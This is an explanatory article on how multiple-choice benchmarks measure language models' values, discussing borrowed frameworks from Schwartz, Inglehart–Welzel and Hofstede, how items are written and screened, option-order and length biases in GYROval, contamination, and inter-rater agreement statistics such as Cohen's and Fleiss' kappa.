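# Measuring the values of language models with multiple-choice benchmarks: design, reliability and the effects of answer format

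## What a value benchmark measures

A value benchmark is a set of questions that researchers put to a language model to find out which values its answers favour. Each question, together with its answer options, is called an item. A typical item describes a situation and offers two courses of action that express different values, and the model has to pick one. Researchers report the pattern of choices across many items as the model's value orientation, meaning the relative weight its answers give to different values, such as security and freedom.

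This definition covers only answers and leaves open whether a model holds values in anything like the way a person does. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) use model "opinions" as shorthand, but regard them as reflections of the people who helped make the model.

### A test without an answer key

Most benchmarks for language models are exams. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 tasks. Every question has a right answer that anyone can check in the key, and a higher score is better.

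A value item has no key, because a sensible person could defend either option. For example:

> A 70-year-old woman lives alone and has fallen twice this winter. Her son asks what he should suggest.
>
> Option 1: Staying in her own flat, where she can keep living as she likes.
>
> Option 2: Moving to a supervised residence, where someone is always close by.

Option 1 expresses freedom and Option 2 expresses security. These are the two poles, or opposed ends, of the dimension that the item is meant to measure. Suppose a model answers the item 20 times and picks Option 1 on 13 of them. If the designers count the freedom pole, the pole share is 13/20 = 0.65. If they count security it is 0.35, which carries the same information. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *CDEval*, a benchmark of 2,953 two-option items, write the share as

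$$\hat P(g) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R} \mathbb{1}[\hat a_k = g]$$

where $g$ is the counted pole, $R$ is the number of times the model answers, and the bracket is worth 1 when answer $k$ falls on $g$ and 0 when it does not. The average over all the items of a dimension is the model's score on that dimension.

Nothing in the formula makes 0.65 better than 0.35. A model can score 0.65 either by varying its answer to every item between runs, or by answering each item the same way every time and favouring freedom in 65% of the scenarios. The second seems much closer to what happens in practice, at least at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next word. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) put 224 two-option items to twenty models at that setting, 30 or 50 times each, and the models repeated their own answers in 91.7% to 100% of runs.

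The score depends heavily on which scenarios the designers wrote. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-4's uncertainty avoidance, roughly a preference for the known and predictable, and found a pole share of 0.27 in items about family and 0.59 in items about wellness. The average across seven domains was 0.40, and a benchmark with more wellness items would have made GPT-4 look more cautious.

It can be unclear whether an item belongs in an exam or in a value benchmark. MoralChoice, a 2023 collection of moral scenarios, contains both kinds. Human annotators largely agreed (about 90%) on the preferable action in 687 of its scenarios and had no shared preference in the other 680. A model that goes against the annotators in the first group has arguably made a mistake, while its choices in the second group show only a leaning. Didenko and colleagues include only items of the second kind.

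### Three borrowed frameworks

Freedom and security are one of many pairs of values that a benchmark can set against each other. Designers mostly choose pairs by borrowing from research on people, and they use three frameworks repeatedly.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the first of them to describe individuals. In *Basic Human Values*, he treats values as desirable goals that hold across situations and differ in importance from person to person. He distinguishes ten and arranges them in a circle in this order: self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards), power (status, and control over people and resources), security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social expectations), tradition (acceptance of inherited customs),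 benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), which is next to self-direction.

Adjacent values on the circle share a motive, so a person can pursue power and achievement together. Opposite values tend to conflict. For example, someone focused on personal success is likely to neglect people who need help. Two dimensions summarise the circle. One runs from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Hedonism sits between openness to change and self-enhancement. Samples from 67 nations fit this structure, and *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) later divided the ten values into 19.

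The circle is useful for writing two-option items. Schwartz (2022) holds that behaviour follows from the trade-off between competing values, and an item with options from opposite sides of the circle forces such a trade-off. An item that set power against achievement would be much harder to interpret, since people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too.

The second framework, by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, places countries on a map with two axes, using the World Values Survey, a series of polls that began in the early 1980s. According to the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular-rational values measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The axis from survival to self-expression values measures how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. Didenko and colleagues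 use closely related axes, which they call sacred–secular and obedient–emancipative.

Geert Hofstede's framework, which CDEval uses, also describes countries. As Beugelsdijk and Welzel (2018), in *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture*, recount, Hofstede surveyed employees of IBM between 1968 and 1973 and derived four dimensions from their answers. Two more came later from other data. The six are:

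- power distance: how far the less powerful accept and expect that power is unequal;
- individualism: how far people feel independent rather than part of a larger whole;
- masculinity: how far a society endorses toughness, competition and sharply separate gender roles;
- uncertainty avoidance: how much anxiety the unknown arouses, and how strong the wish for fixed habits is;
- long-term orientation: whether people see the world as changing, so that they must always prepare for the future;
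- indulgence: whether people think it good to follow their impulses, or see life as mainly duty.

Critics have questioned whether the staff of one company can represent a nation, and whether there are six dimensions. Beugelsdijk and Welzel derived three dimensions from data on 495,011 people in 110 countries.

### Why the scores do not convert

Didenko and colleagues call the three frameworks "mutually non-translatable", since, for example, a position on Schwartz's self-direction has no counterpart on the sacred–secular axis. That seems right for a model's score but a little too strong for countries, where the frameworks overlap a good deal. Beugelsdijk and Welzel report that two of the dimensions behind Schwartz's values reproduce the Inglehart–Welzel map turned by 45 degrees. Minkov and Kaasa (2024), in *Aligning Schwartz's model of culture with that of Minkov-Hofstede*, also treat the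 Inglehart–Welzel map as a rotated and flipped version of a common two-dimensional pattern, which a revised form of Hofstede's model matches closely. They find that Schwartz's model fits less well because it misses the contrast between East Asia and both Latin America and Africa. They attribute this largely to how Schwartz processes the answers, and the pattern reappears in the raw scores.

All of this concerns national averages. Two traits that go together across countries can occur separately in a single respondent. Many people are devout and also insist on choosing their own path, and the correlation between national averages would not help predict how such a person answers an item about religion. A language model answering a benchmark is much more like one unusual respondent than like a country, so a rotation that works for countries does not justify converting the model's scores.

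The model's scores and Hofstede's country scores are also in different units. To compare GPT-3.5 with human societies, Wang and colleagues multiplied the country scores by 0.01 and computed each country's similarity to the model as 1/(1 + d), where d is the straight-line distance between the country's rescaled scores and the model's pole shares over the six dimensions. The United States was closest, at 0.78 when the questions were in English. But a country score of 60 on individualism does not mean that 60% of its people chose the individualist option. Hofstede obtained the scores by comparing countries with each other, and Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* warns that the numbers "do not really 'mean' anything" and that only the worldwide pattern matters.

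In a hypothetical example, two countries score 40 and 90, and a model has a pole share of 0.60, treated as a score of 60. The model is nearer to the first country. If both countries' scores drop by 15 points, to 25 and 75, the gap between them is still 50 points, but the model is now nearer to the second. A claim that a model "is closest to the United States" therefore depends partly on where the scale's zero is set.

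### Reliability, validity and two kinds of agreement

Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or varies it in ways that should not matter. Validity is how far it captures what its makers say it captures. A measurement can have the first without the second. Imagine a program that picks Option 2 whatever the options say. In GYROval, Option 2 carries the counted pole in 129 of the 141 items that a word-based check could classify, and the main run kept the options in a fixed order. On those items the program would score 0.915, a very secular and emancipative result, and it would do so every time. (How far real models lean towards a position or a letter is a matter for the section on the order and labels of the options.)

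Reports on value benchmarks use the word "agreement" for two largely unrelated things. The first is agreement between people about what an item means. If five raters see the item about the woman of 70, perhaps three will say that Option 1 expresses freedom, while two see attachment to the family home, which is closer to tradition. Such a split is a problem with the item, and questioning the model won't reveal it. The second is agreement between a model's own answers when the same item is repeated. If a model chooses Option 1 on all 20 runs, its answer is stable, but this doesn't show which value the answer reflects. Raters can also agree unanimously about an item that a model answers as if at random.

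GYROval's figure of 91.7% to 100% measures self-agreement, but a reader could easily mistake it for agreement among the experts who screened the items. Didenko and colleagues note that the released materials don't record the criteria for including items or how often the three experts agreed. High self-agreement doesn't make up for that missing information. Both kinds of evidence are generally scarce in the field. Only three of the fourteen earlier instruments they review had a statistic on whether the instrument's own measurements repeat.

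### From opinion polls to benchmarks

In March 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced OpinionQA, the best-known dataset for giving human surveys to language models. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer letter, rather than a single chosen answer, then left out the option to refuse and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one. They compared this distribution with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65.

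The comparison takes account of how far apart the options are. The researchers numbered the answers from 1 to N and calculated how much probability has to move, and over how many steps, to turn one distribution into the other (the 1-Wasserstein distance, W). Alignment on a question is 1 − W/(N − 1). If every human answers "a great deal" on a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on the next option, "a fair amount", has alignment 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, and one that puts it all on "not at all" has 0. Unlike a pole share, alignment needs a human population to compare with, and its value depends on which one is used.

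Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the nine models was. One of the newest models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas people disagree even within one party. Santurkar and colleagues described OpinionQA as "a probe rather than a benchmark" because matching the public exactly may not be desirable. They left open whether leanings in multiple-choice answers carry over to ordinary conversation, which later studies examined.

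At about the same time, other researchers were giving models psychologists' questionnaires, including the World Values Survey, Hofstede's own questionnaire and personality tests. *The high dimensional psychological profile and cultural bias of ChatGPT* (2024) used 44 questionnaires and found that ChatGPT scored above human norms on grit and narcissism and below them on psychopathy. An earlier result had given reason to be suspicious of such scores. In *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023), the smallest version of GPT-2 rated 97% of statements "very accurate" as descriptions of itself, and 99% when the options came in reverse order. Because some statements count against a trait, the scoring turned this near-constant answer into a mixture of top and bottom marks, which could be mistaken for a personality with strong views.

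Wang and colleagues considered Hofstede's questionnaire, which has only 24 items, too short for comparing models, so they had GPT-4 write new scenarios and then checked these by hand. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, returned to a Schwartz questionnaire for a new purpose, to test whether a model's ratings within one session were related to one another in the way a person's are. With ordinary prompts they were not, but the pattern came close to the human one when the prompt told the model to answer as a person who cares about one particular value.

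What a score must get right depends on how it is used. Comparing models is the least demanding use, because only their order has to hold up. In CDEval, for example, GPT-4 had a share of 0.24 on power distance and Baichuan2-13B-Chat, a Chinese model, had 0.54. Audits require more. Didenko and colleagues consider governments worried about relying on foreign-trained models for local decisions. An auditor there wants to know how far a model leans, so the level of the score matters. In their data, the order of the models was fairly stable but the level was not. Averaged over all twenty models, the share on the counted pole was 0.57 when the model had to act for someone and 0.80 when it judged another person's behaviour.

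Claims about the values that training instils are the hardest to support, because they require comparing two models that differ only in their training. Santurkar and colleagues found that the OpenAI models tuned on human feedback sided more with liberal, educated and wealthy Americans than the untuned ones did. AI21's tuned model, though, answered much like the untuned models. Some of the "untuned" models may also have had instruction training, since the companies had published so little about their systems.

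## Writing the items

The people who write a benchmark's items influence its result through their choices. They can reuse a questionnaire that psychologists have tested on people, or write new items. They can ask about principles or about concrete situations. They can also have a language model draft the items, as most teams now do.

### Old questionnaires or new scenarios

Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024) made the most use of existing material in *ValueBench*. They collected 44 psychological inventories that together measure 453 dimensions, including Schwartz's values, Hofstede's dimensions, personality traits and beliefs about fate. They rewrote each item as a first-person statement, and noted which dimension it belongs to and whether agreement counts for or against that dimension. Reusing these items is attractive because psychologists had already worked out, with human respondents, what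 each one measures.

Ren and colleagues first used a language model to turn each statement into a question that a user might ask. For example, one statement that measures the desire to gain face is about hoping that others know of one's association with "some big names". It became a question about whether the user should hope for this. The tested model answered in its own words, and GPT-4 Turbo rated how far the answer leaned towards yes on a scale from 0 to 10.

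The rewording gives up part of what made the inventories attractive, because respondents now advise somebody else instead of saying what they want themselves. For the item about big names, three models rated their own agreement with the statement at 0, 6 and 0, while their advice scored 8, 1 and 9. The model that agreed most scored lowest on advice, although this is only one item. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that rewording may add noise and bias to items whose validity depends on the original text.

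The main reason not to use a questionnaire's original wording is contamination, which means that the model has already seen the test in training. Psychologists publish their questionnaires in papers and on websites, often with the scoring rules. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, think models have probably trained on the popular ones. Didenko and colleagues cite documented cases of contamination for the Big Five Inventory, a personality test, and for the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures Schwartz's values.

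Contamination lets a model recall the right answers to an exam. In a value questionnaire, it may instead lead the model to repeat the answers that people typically give in published studies, or to identify what the questionnaire measures and produce the profile that readers expect of a polite assistant. Either way, the model's score would be a poor guide to how it handles a user's actual problem.

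New scenarios reduce this risk, but nobody has validated them. Didenko and colleagues accepted this drawback when they made GYROval, and they cite a result that illustrates it. Nguyen and Ahmad gave models ten questions from an international values survey and compared the noise in each question with the differences between models. When they went back to the survey's original wording, the ratio of noise to model differences for their least stable question fell from 1.45 to 0.95, apparently because their paraphrase had added noise.

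New items also stop being new once later models can train on them, and the items from GYROval, CDEval and several similar benchmarks have been published online. Anyone who wants to audit models for years would probably have to keep some items private.

### Statements and situations

In one of the Schwartz items in ValueBench, respondents say whether helping the people around them is very important. This suits a person better than a chatbot, which has no people around it in the ordinary sense, and almost any model trained to be helpful will agree. Han and colleagues make a similar complaint about "I am talkative". Abstract statements also make it obvious which value they measure. Concrete situations make it less obvious and are closer to what users ask models about.

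But the facts in a situation also affect the answer. In the item about the woman of 70 who has fallen twice this winter, a model may recommend the supervised residence because it puts security above freedom, or just because it gives a third fall a high probability. If she had fallen once, the same model might recommend her own flat. An item like this therefore measures a value together with an estimate of the risk, and only a set of items with varied facts can begin to separate them.

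Situations also involve more than two values, as DailyDilemmas shows. Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024), in *DailyDilemmas*, started from short descriptions of everyday actions in Social Chemistry, a dataset based on Reddit posts, and chose actions on which they expected people to disagree at least somewhat. GPT-4 did the rest in steps:

1. It turned each action into three sentences: a background, a complication and a question with two possible answers.
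2. It wrote a story of about 80 words on what could go wrong after each choice.
3. It listed everyone affected, and the values at stake for each of them.

This produced more than 50,000 dilemmas. The researchers dropped values that appeared in fewer than 100 of them, which left 301 values. They then sorted the dilemmas into 17 topics and drew 80 from each, for a total of 1,360.

In one dilemma, a guest dislikes a dish that a friend has worked hard on. The values GPT-4 lists for eating it include respect for others' effort, self-sacrifice and care, but also the professionalism of health-care providers, because in GPT-4's story the guest gets food poisoning. If we simply count the values listed for each choice, a model that chooses to eat the dish gets a point for professionalism. Its choice doesn't show how much it values effort, because GPT-4 lists "effort" for both eating and refusing.

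*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) describes another DailyDilemmas item, about whether a woman called Emma should disclose her health status. Disclosure is linked to six values (honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love) and silence to three (self, independence and privacy). A model that chooses disclosure counts as preferring all six to all three, even if only honesty affected its choice. If honesty and love appear together often enough, the score for love will largely follow the score for honesty.

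The labelling prompt in *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) avoids this by having a model name the single most dominant value behind each option in one to four words. This gives a clean contrast, but it can be hard to judge which value is dominant. Two careful readers of Emma's dilemma could easily disagree about whether disclosure is mainly about honesty or courage.

### Who writes the items, and who screens them

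CDEval is a typical example of a benchmark whose items were written by a model to a specification. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a Hofstede dimension with a short definition, a topic such as teaching methods, and a template with fields for the question, "An option indicating Individualism" and the collectivist option. At first, GPT-4 wrote five items per request. Later requests included randomly chosen earlier items as examples, to increase variety. Research students from the group then checked that each item fitted its dimension, that the two options clearly differed and that the scenario was natural, and they reworded or removed items where necessary.

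MoralChoice used people at more stages, according to the review by Didenko and colleagues. Its scenarios are based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality. For the clear-cut half, GPT-4 wrote 1,142 scenarios. The researchers pruned them, had three paid annotators judge each remaining one, and removed those the annotators found ambiguous, which left 687. For the ambiguous half, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand, ten for each rule. They then used an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to generate 2,000 more like these, and cut the collection to 680.

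AIRiskDilemmas, which concerns risky behaviour by AI systems, was built almost entirely with one model. Didenko and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded each of 1,040 questions about advanced AI into ten dilemmas, with the instruction that they should "have no definite answer". The benchmark is a random sample of 3,000 of these dilemmas. Claude also labelled the values behind each action and sorted them into 16 classes, which the designers had derived from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. If Claude misinterpreted a value when writing a dilemma, it would probably repeat the error when labelling. Human annotators checked the labels of 150 dilemmas, or 5%.

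A model that writes the items also influences which values come up. In DailyDilemmas, fairness appears in 35% of the dilemmas and purity in few, and truthfulness accounts for more than half of the entries under Aristotle's virtues. Chiu and colleagues attribute this to a preference of GPT-4's. They may be right, but the Reddit material or the request for an "ethical dilemma" could also have caused it. They could not compare GPT-4's dilemmas with another model's, because the other models they tried could not follow the instructions. They can correct for the uneven counts when they compute scores, but a handful of dilemmas is still weak evidence about purity.

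Chiu and colleagues also checked whether the dilemmas resemble real life. For each of 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, they retrieved the three most similar dilemmas, and they judged about half of the 90 matches to be actually similar. This is limited support, because they looked only at the closest matches, and some resemblance was to be expected since the seed actions also came from Reddit.

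GPT-4 wrote CDEval and then answered it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same with GYROval. A model may well favour options phrased the way it would phrase them, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Didenko and colleagues test for this. Having a second model write half of the items would show whether it matters.

### Value Portrait: raters decide what an item measures

When designers ask a model to write an option that indicates individualism, they assume that the option will indicate it. In a similar task, Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer users' questions in a way that reflected one particular Schwartz value without naming it. They then checked whether people who held that value were especially likely to agree with the answer, which was true of only 9 answers out of 80.

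One question was what to do when lonely. For the value of power, GPT-4o recommended making connections in influential circles to raise one's social standing. Han and colleagues find this forced and exaggerated. Even people who care a lot about status may not identify with it.

So they reversed the procedure. GPT-4o wrote answers with no particular value in mind, and the raters' own values determined what each answer measured.

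About 1.1 million candidate questions came from four sources: two collections of chatbot conversations, Reddit, and the advice column Dear Abby. Simple rules removed most of them. For example, a Reddit post had to have at least 30 reactions and less than 70% agreement among users. GPT-4o-mini then removed harmful and purely factual questions and selected those that touched on many values. A final manual review left 104 questions, 26 from each source. GPT-4o wrote five different answers to each, for a total of 520 question–answer pairs.

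Next, 681 people used a six-point scale to rate how similar the answers were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each pair. At the end they filled in a 21-item Schwartz questionnaire. For every pair and every value, the researchers computed the Spearman rank correlation between people's ratings of the answer and their questionnaire scores for the value. The correlation is 1 if raters who hold the value more strongly always agree more with the answer, 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if the order is reversed. A pair becomes an item for a value if the correlation is at least 0.3 and statistically significant (p < 0.05), so each of the 520 candidate pairs may measure several values or none.

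Some of the results are surprising. Another answer to the question about loneliness, which suggests getting back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues, correlates at 0.49 with achievement, 0.37 with power and −0.34 with benevolence. People would be unlikely to choose those labels by intuition. An answer to "What is love?" that mentions emotional connection and constant nurturing correlates at 0.33 with power and −0.31 with benevolence.

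As many as two in five of these correlations could be due to chance. With 520 pairs and ten values, there are 5,200 correlations in total. In a group of 46 raters, a correlation stronger than 0.3 in either direction occurs by chance about 4% of the time, so roughly 220 would pass that threshold even if the raters' values had nothing to do with their ratings. Han and colleagues found 549, so the ratings clearly contain real information. The correlation about love, however, seems likely to be due to chance. Repeating the ratings with new people would identify most of the chance correlations.

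Han and colleagues also support their items with the distances between values on Schwartz's circle. When an answer correlates with two values in the same direction, the values are on average 1.59 steps apart, compared with 3.54 when the directions differ. This fits the theory, but accidental correlations would probably produce the same pattern. For example, power and achievement go together in people, so an answer that correlates with one by chance will tend to correlate with the other.

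They also applied their method to 20 items from each of two older datasets, ValueNet and FULCRA, in which annotators or models had labelled the values. Only one item from ValueNet and two from FULCRA correlated with their labelled values. This is much worse than a designer would hope, though the figures are likely too low because 40 raters per item would have been too few to detect many weaker correlations.

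Designers of two-option benchmarks should be somewhat worried, but 9 out of 80 is too pessimistic a figure for them. An individualist option in CDEval only has to be more individualist than the option next to it, which is much easier to achieve than appealing specifically to individualists. However, no human respondents have answered GYROval's items, so its labels depend on the instructions to the model and the judgement of three reviewers.

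### GYROval: a full grid and its flaws

The raters in Value Portrait determine the mix of items as well as the labels. The most common value has 3.7 times as many items as the rarest, which is better than in ValueNet (9.8) or FULCRA (18.4), but not something the designers could set. Didenko and colleagues fixed the mix of GYROval in advance by crossing three features:

- seven themes, the same as in CDEval: arts, education, family, lifestyle, science, wellness and work;
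- four decision roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf, and judging another person's behaviour;
- eight value facets: agnosticism, relativism, scepticism and defiance on the sacred–secular axis, and autonomy, choice, equality and voice on the obedient–emancipative axis.

Every combination has one item, which gives 7 × 4 × 8 = 224 items, or 112 per axis. Each role has 56 items, with the same number from every theme and every facet.

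The grid makes comparisons between roles much cleaner. Models chose the emancipative option far more often when they judged someone than when they acted for someone, and this can't be because one role had more items about family. But each role has its own 56 stories, so the result could also arise if the stories about judging happened to have more appealing emancipative options. Didenko and colleagues could have written 56 stories and recast each one for all four roles. That would also have made 224 items, and it would have separated the effect of the role from the effect of the story.

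Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the items. The three reviewers accepted 91 from a first batch, and the model used these as examples when writing the rest, which then went through the same screening. This is efficient, but any pattern in the first 91 that the reviewers overlooked could spread to the whole set.

Didenko and colleagues later audited their own files and found some problems that affect the scores and others that are minor. Among the minor problems, one item appears twice, so the file has 225 rows, and each axis is spelled two ways, so a script that doesn't merge the spellings would count four axes instead of two.

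The most serious one is the imbalance in option order. As noted earlier, the counted pole comes second in 129 of the 141 items that a word-based check could classify. Depending on the other 84 items, it comes second in 57% to 95% of the full set. A fill-in form like CDEval's, which assigns each pole to a fixed field, could easily produce this imbalance. It does less harm in CDEval because Wang and colleagues showed models every item in both orders, whereas GYROval's main run used only one.

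Second options are also longer than first options, averaging 73.4 characters against 67.6, and they contain more hedging words, such as "perhaps" or "might" (0.40 per option against 0.22). Words of obligation are about equally common in both. Since the second option usually expresses the pole that counts toward the score, a preference for longer or more cautious options would shift a model's score in the same direction as a preference for second options.

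Length is a weaker cue than position. The second option is longer by an average of less than six characters, about one short word. Judging by the reported test statistic (t = 6.12), this difference varies so much between items that the second option is probably shorter in about a third of them. A model that always picked the longer option would therefore get a much less extreme score than one that always picked the second.

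The effects of length and hedging are harder to remove than a preference for a slot. Showing the options in both orders cancels the slot preference, but a longer or more cautious option stays that way in either position. Hedging can also change what an option proposes. If the option for the woman of 70 were "Moving to a supervised residence, perhaps for a trial month", a model might choose it because she could change her mind, which has more to do with freedom than with security. On the sacred–secular axis, some hedging is part of the value itself, since it's difficult to write an agnostic option that expresses no doubt.

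### What to check before running a model

A drafter can find most of these problems without a language model by scoring a few simple rules as if they were models. One rule always picks the second option, another picks the longer option, and another picks the option with more hedging words. On a balanced set, each rule should get a pole share close to 0.5, overall and within each theme.

A rule that always picks the more active option is worth adding. In DailyDilemmas, Action 1 is always to do something and Action 2 is not to do it. Privacy often means keeping quiet, so a model that is reluctant to intervene could look like one that cares about privacy. The remedy is to write some items in which protecting privacy requires action, such as asking a colleague to delete a photo.

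Several other checks require reading or simple bookkeeping:

- The writer should record the counted pole of each item in a separate column when drafting it, and assign the slots at random. Didenko and colleagues had to reconstruct the poles from the wording, which is why 84 items remained unclassified.
- Each option should express one main value, and no value should count for both options.
- The facts should vary, so that the cautious option is sometimes clearly sensible and sometimes excessive. If one option is better on every count, the item belongs in an exam.
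- Neither option should name its value. "Respecting her freedom" tells the model what the item is about.
- Themes and roles should occur in equal numbers for each pole, and a search for near-duplicates should come before the final count.
- The set has to be large enough for the differences that researchers want to detect. Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation that finding a difference of 0.03 reliably takes about 1,000 items, more than four times as many as GYROval has.

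An item can pass all of these checks and still measure the wrong thing. For example, the drafter may have labelled an option "freedom" when other people don't see freedom in it, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

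## Checking the items with human raters

A designer who has labelled an option "freedom" can test the label by showing the option to several raters who work separately and don't know how it was labelled. Each rater picks a value from a list, or answers yes or no to "Does this option express freedom?" Inter-rater agreement is how much more their answers match than they would by chance.

The raters' answers also have to match the designer's label. If five raters all say that an option labelled "freedom" expresses tradition, they agree perfectly but the label is still wrong.

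### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 options reflects freedom, and they give the same answer on 80 of them. Their percentage agreement is 80%. Each says "yes" to 70 options and "no" to 30, so both say "yes" to 60, both say "no" to 20, and they disagree on the other 20.

They would often have agreed without reading anything. If each had said "yes" to a random 70% of the options, both would say "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both "no" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Cohen's kappa subtracts it from the observed agreement and divides by the most that the raters could have gained over chance:

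$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} = 0.52$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative below that. These two raters' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect.

Which coefficient to use depends on how many raters there are and what they do:

- Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both judge every option. A weighted version is for rating scales, where a 4 against a 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.
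- Fleiss' kappa is for three or more raters who choose among fixed labels. Every option needs the same number of ratings, but they can come from different people.
- Krippendorff's alpha is for any number of raters, works with labels or scales, and tolerates missing answers, which are common in online work.

Fleiss' kappa starts from the share of rater pairs that chose the same label. In the earlier example, five raters split three to two between freedom and tradition. Of their ten pairs, three agree on freedom and one agrees on tradition, so agreement on this option is 0.40. Fleiss' kappa averages this share over all the options and corrects for chance as before, using how often the raters as a group chose each label.

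Alpha uses disagreement instead and equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same option and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole set. For the two raters above, alpha is 0.53, almost the same as kappa.

None of these works well when raters mark passages of text, because the passages vary in length and position. *Taking a SEAT* (2025), a study of how Dutch residents justified their views on energy policy, used Fleiss' kappa for labels. For marked passages, it instead measured how well one rater's selection predicted another's.

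### When one answer dominates

Kappa can be low even though raters agree on most options. In the table below, two raters always agree on 80 of 100 options, and only the number of "yes" answers changes.

| "Yes" answers per rater | Both say "yes" | Both say "no" | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 70 | 60 | 20 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 80 | 70 | 10 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
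| 90 | 80 | 0 | 0.82 | −0.11 |

The last row shows a real problem with the ratings, although people sometimes treat such results as a defect of kappa. Each rater found ten options without freedom in them, but they didn't agree on any, so their 80% agreement is no evidence that they can tell options with freedom from options without it.

Percentage agreement can also be misleadingly high when a value is rare. In *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) had three crowdworkers read each of 5,270 short arguments and answer yes or no for each of 54 values, which produced about 850,000 judgements. "Be neat and tidy" was assigned to 0.2% of the 5,020 American arguments, or about ten. If two raters each chose it for ten arguments, but never for the same one, they would still agree on 99.6% of the arguments, with a kappa of about zero. Averaging percentage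 agreement over 54 mostly rare values would give almost any group of raters a high score, so benchmark developers should report kappa or alpha for each value separately.

A designer can easily create this imbalance by accident. If the raters see every option next to its intended value and only have to confirm it, nearly all the answers will be "yes". Pairing half of the options with a wrong value fixes this, and it also catches raters who approve everything.

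### What benchmarks have published

The human check of Claude's labels in AIRiskDilemmas comes closest to a proper check of value labels. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked two raters how far the listed value supported the action in 150 dilemmas, from 1 (strongly opposes) to 5 (strongly supports). The average score was 4.25, and weighted kappa was 0.61.

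The average score is the evidence that Claude's labels fit. Kappa measures only how far the two raters agreed on which labels fit better or worse, and it could have been just as high if they had both rejected half of them. Because most scores were near the top, chance agreement was probably high, so a kappa of 0.61 is somewhat more impressive than it looks. But the raters were judging values Claude had suggested, and people can usually find some sense in a suggested value. They also couldn't add values that Claude had missed. Asking them to name the values themselves would have been a much harder test.

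*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports rater agreement for MoralChoice as percentages, without correcting for chance. Three raters judged whether Action 1 was clearly preferable to Action 2 in the low-ambiguity scenarios. All three gave the same answer in 90.01% of cases, and at least two did in 99.56%. The second figure is almost uninformative, because at least two of any three raters must agree when there are only two possible answers.

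The first figure also needs care. GPT-4 was instructed to make Action 1 the obvious choice every time, so a rater who clicked "yes" without reading would have agreed with most of the others. If the 90.01% describes the scenarios that survived the screening, and the raters split two to one in favour of "yes" on the other 9.99%, Fleiss' kappa is −0.03. The screening had removed every scenario that a majority considered unclear, and kappa can't rise above zero without any agreement on "no", so the low value doesn't mean that the raters were guessing. Including the votes on the discarded scenarios would allow a fairer calculation.

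Scherrer and colleagues did not ask raters this question about MoralChoice's 680 high-ambiguity scenarios. Didenko and colleagues say there is no consensus on the preferable action in those scenarios, but this is based on the judgement of Scherrer and colleagues, who reviewed the scenarios themselves.

For both halves, the raters did mark which of Gert's ten moral rules each action breaks, and this is closer to labelling a value. All three agreed on 83.21% of these labels in the low-ambiguity half and on 69.79% in the high-ambiguity half. Agreement seems to be lower in the kind of scenario that value benchmarks use. Part of the difference may come from the procedure, because raters in the low-ambiguity half saw the detailed questions only if they had first said that the action did harm or violated trust.

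It is also unclear how far either figure is above chance. The designers generally aimed for one broken rule per scenario, so "no" is the right answer to most of the questions. Three people who each said "yes" to a random tenth of the questions would all agree on 73% of them.

GYROval has no agreement figure for its three reviewers. Didenko and colleagues themselves contrast this with CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge whose designers required at least four of five annotators to agree on each question. A value benchmark could adopt the same rule, but it would still need an agreement coefficient. If five raters guessed at random between two poles, at least four would pick the intended one about 19% of the time (6 cases in 32), so a fair number of meaningless items would pass.

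Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023), in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, extended the collection of arguments to 9,324. They merged the three raters' answers into a single label with MACE, a program that estimates how reliable each rater is and weights their answers accordingly. They then inspected 727 arguments by hand. These were all 359 from two special sources and about 370 others on which MACE was close to undecided, roughly 8% of the new arguments from the remaining sources. The share with some disagreement must be larger, because MACE can usually settle a two-to-one split.

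Another drawback of merging is that a program like MACE may treat a careful rater as unreliable if they read arguments in an unusual way and so often disagree with the other two.

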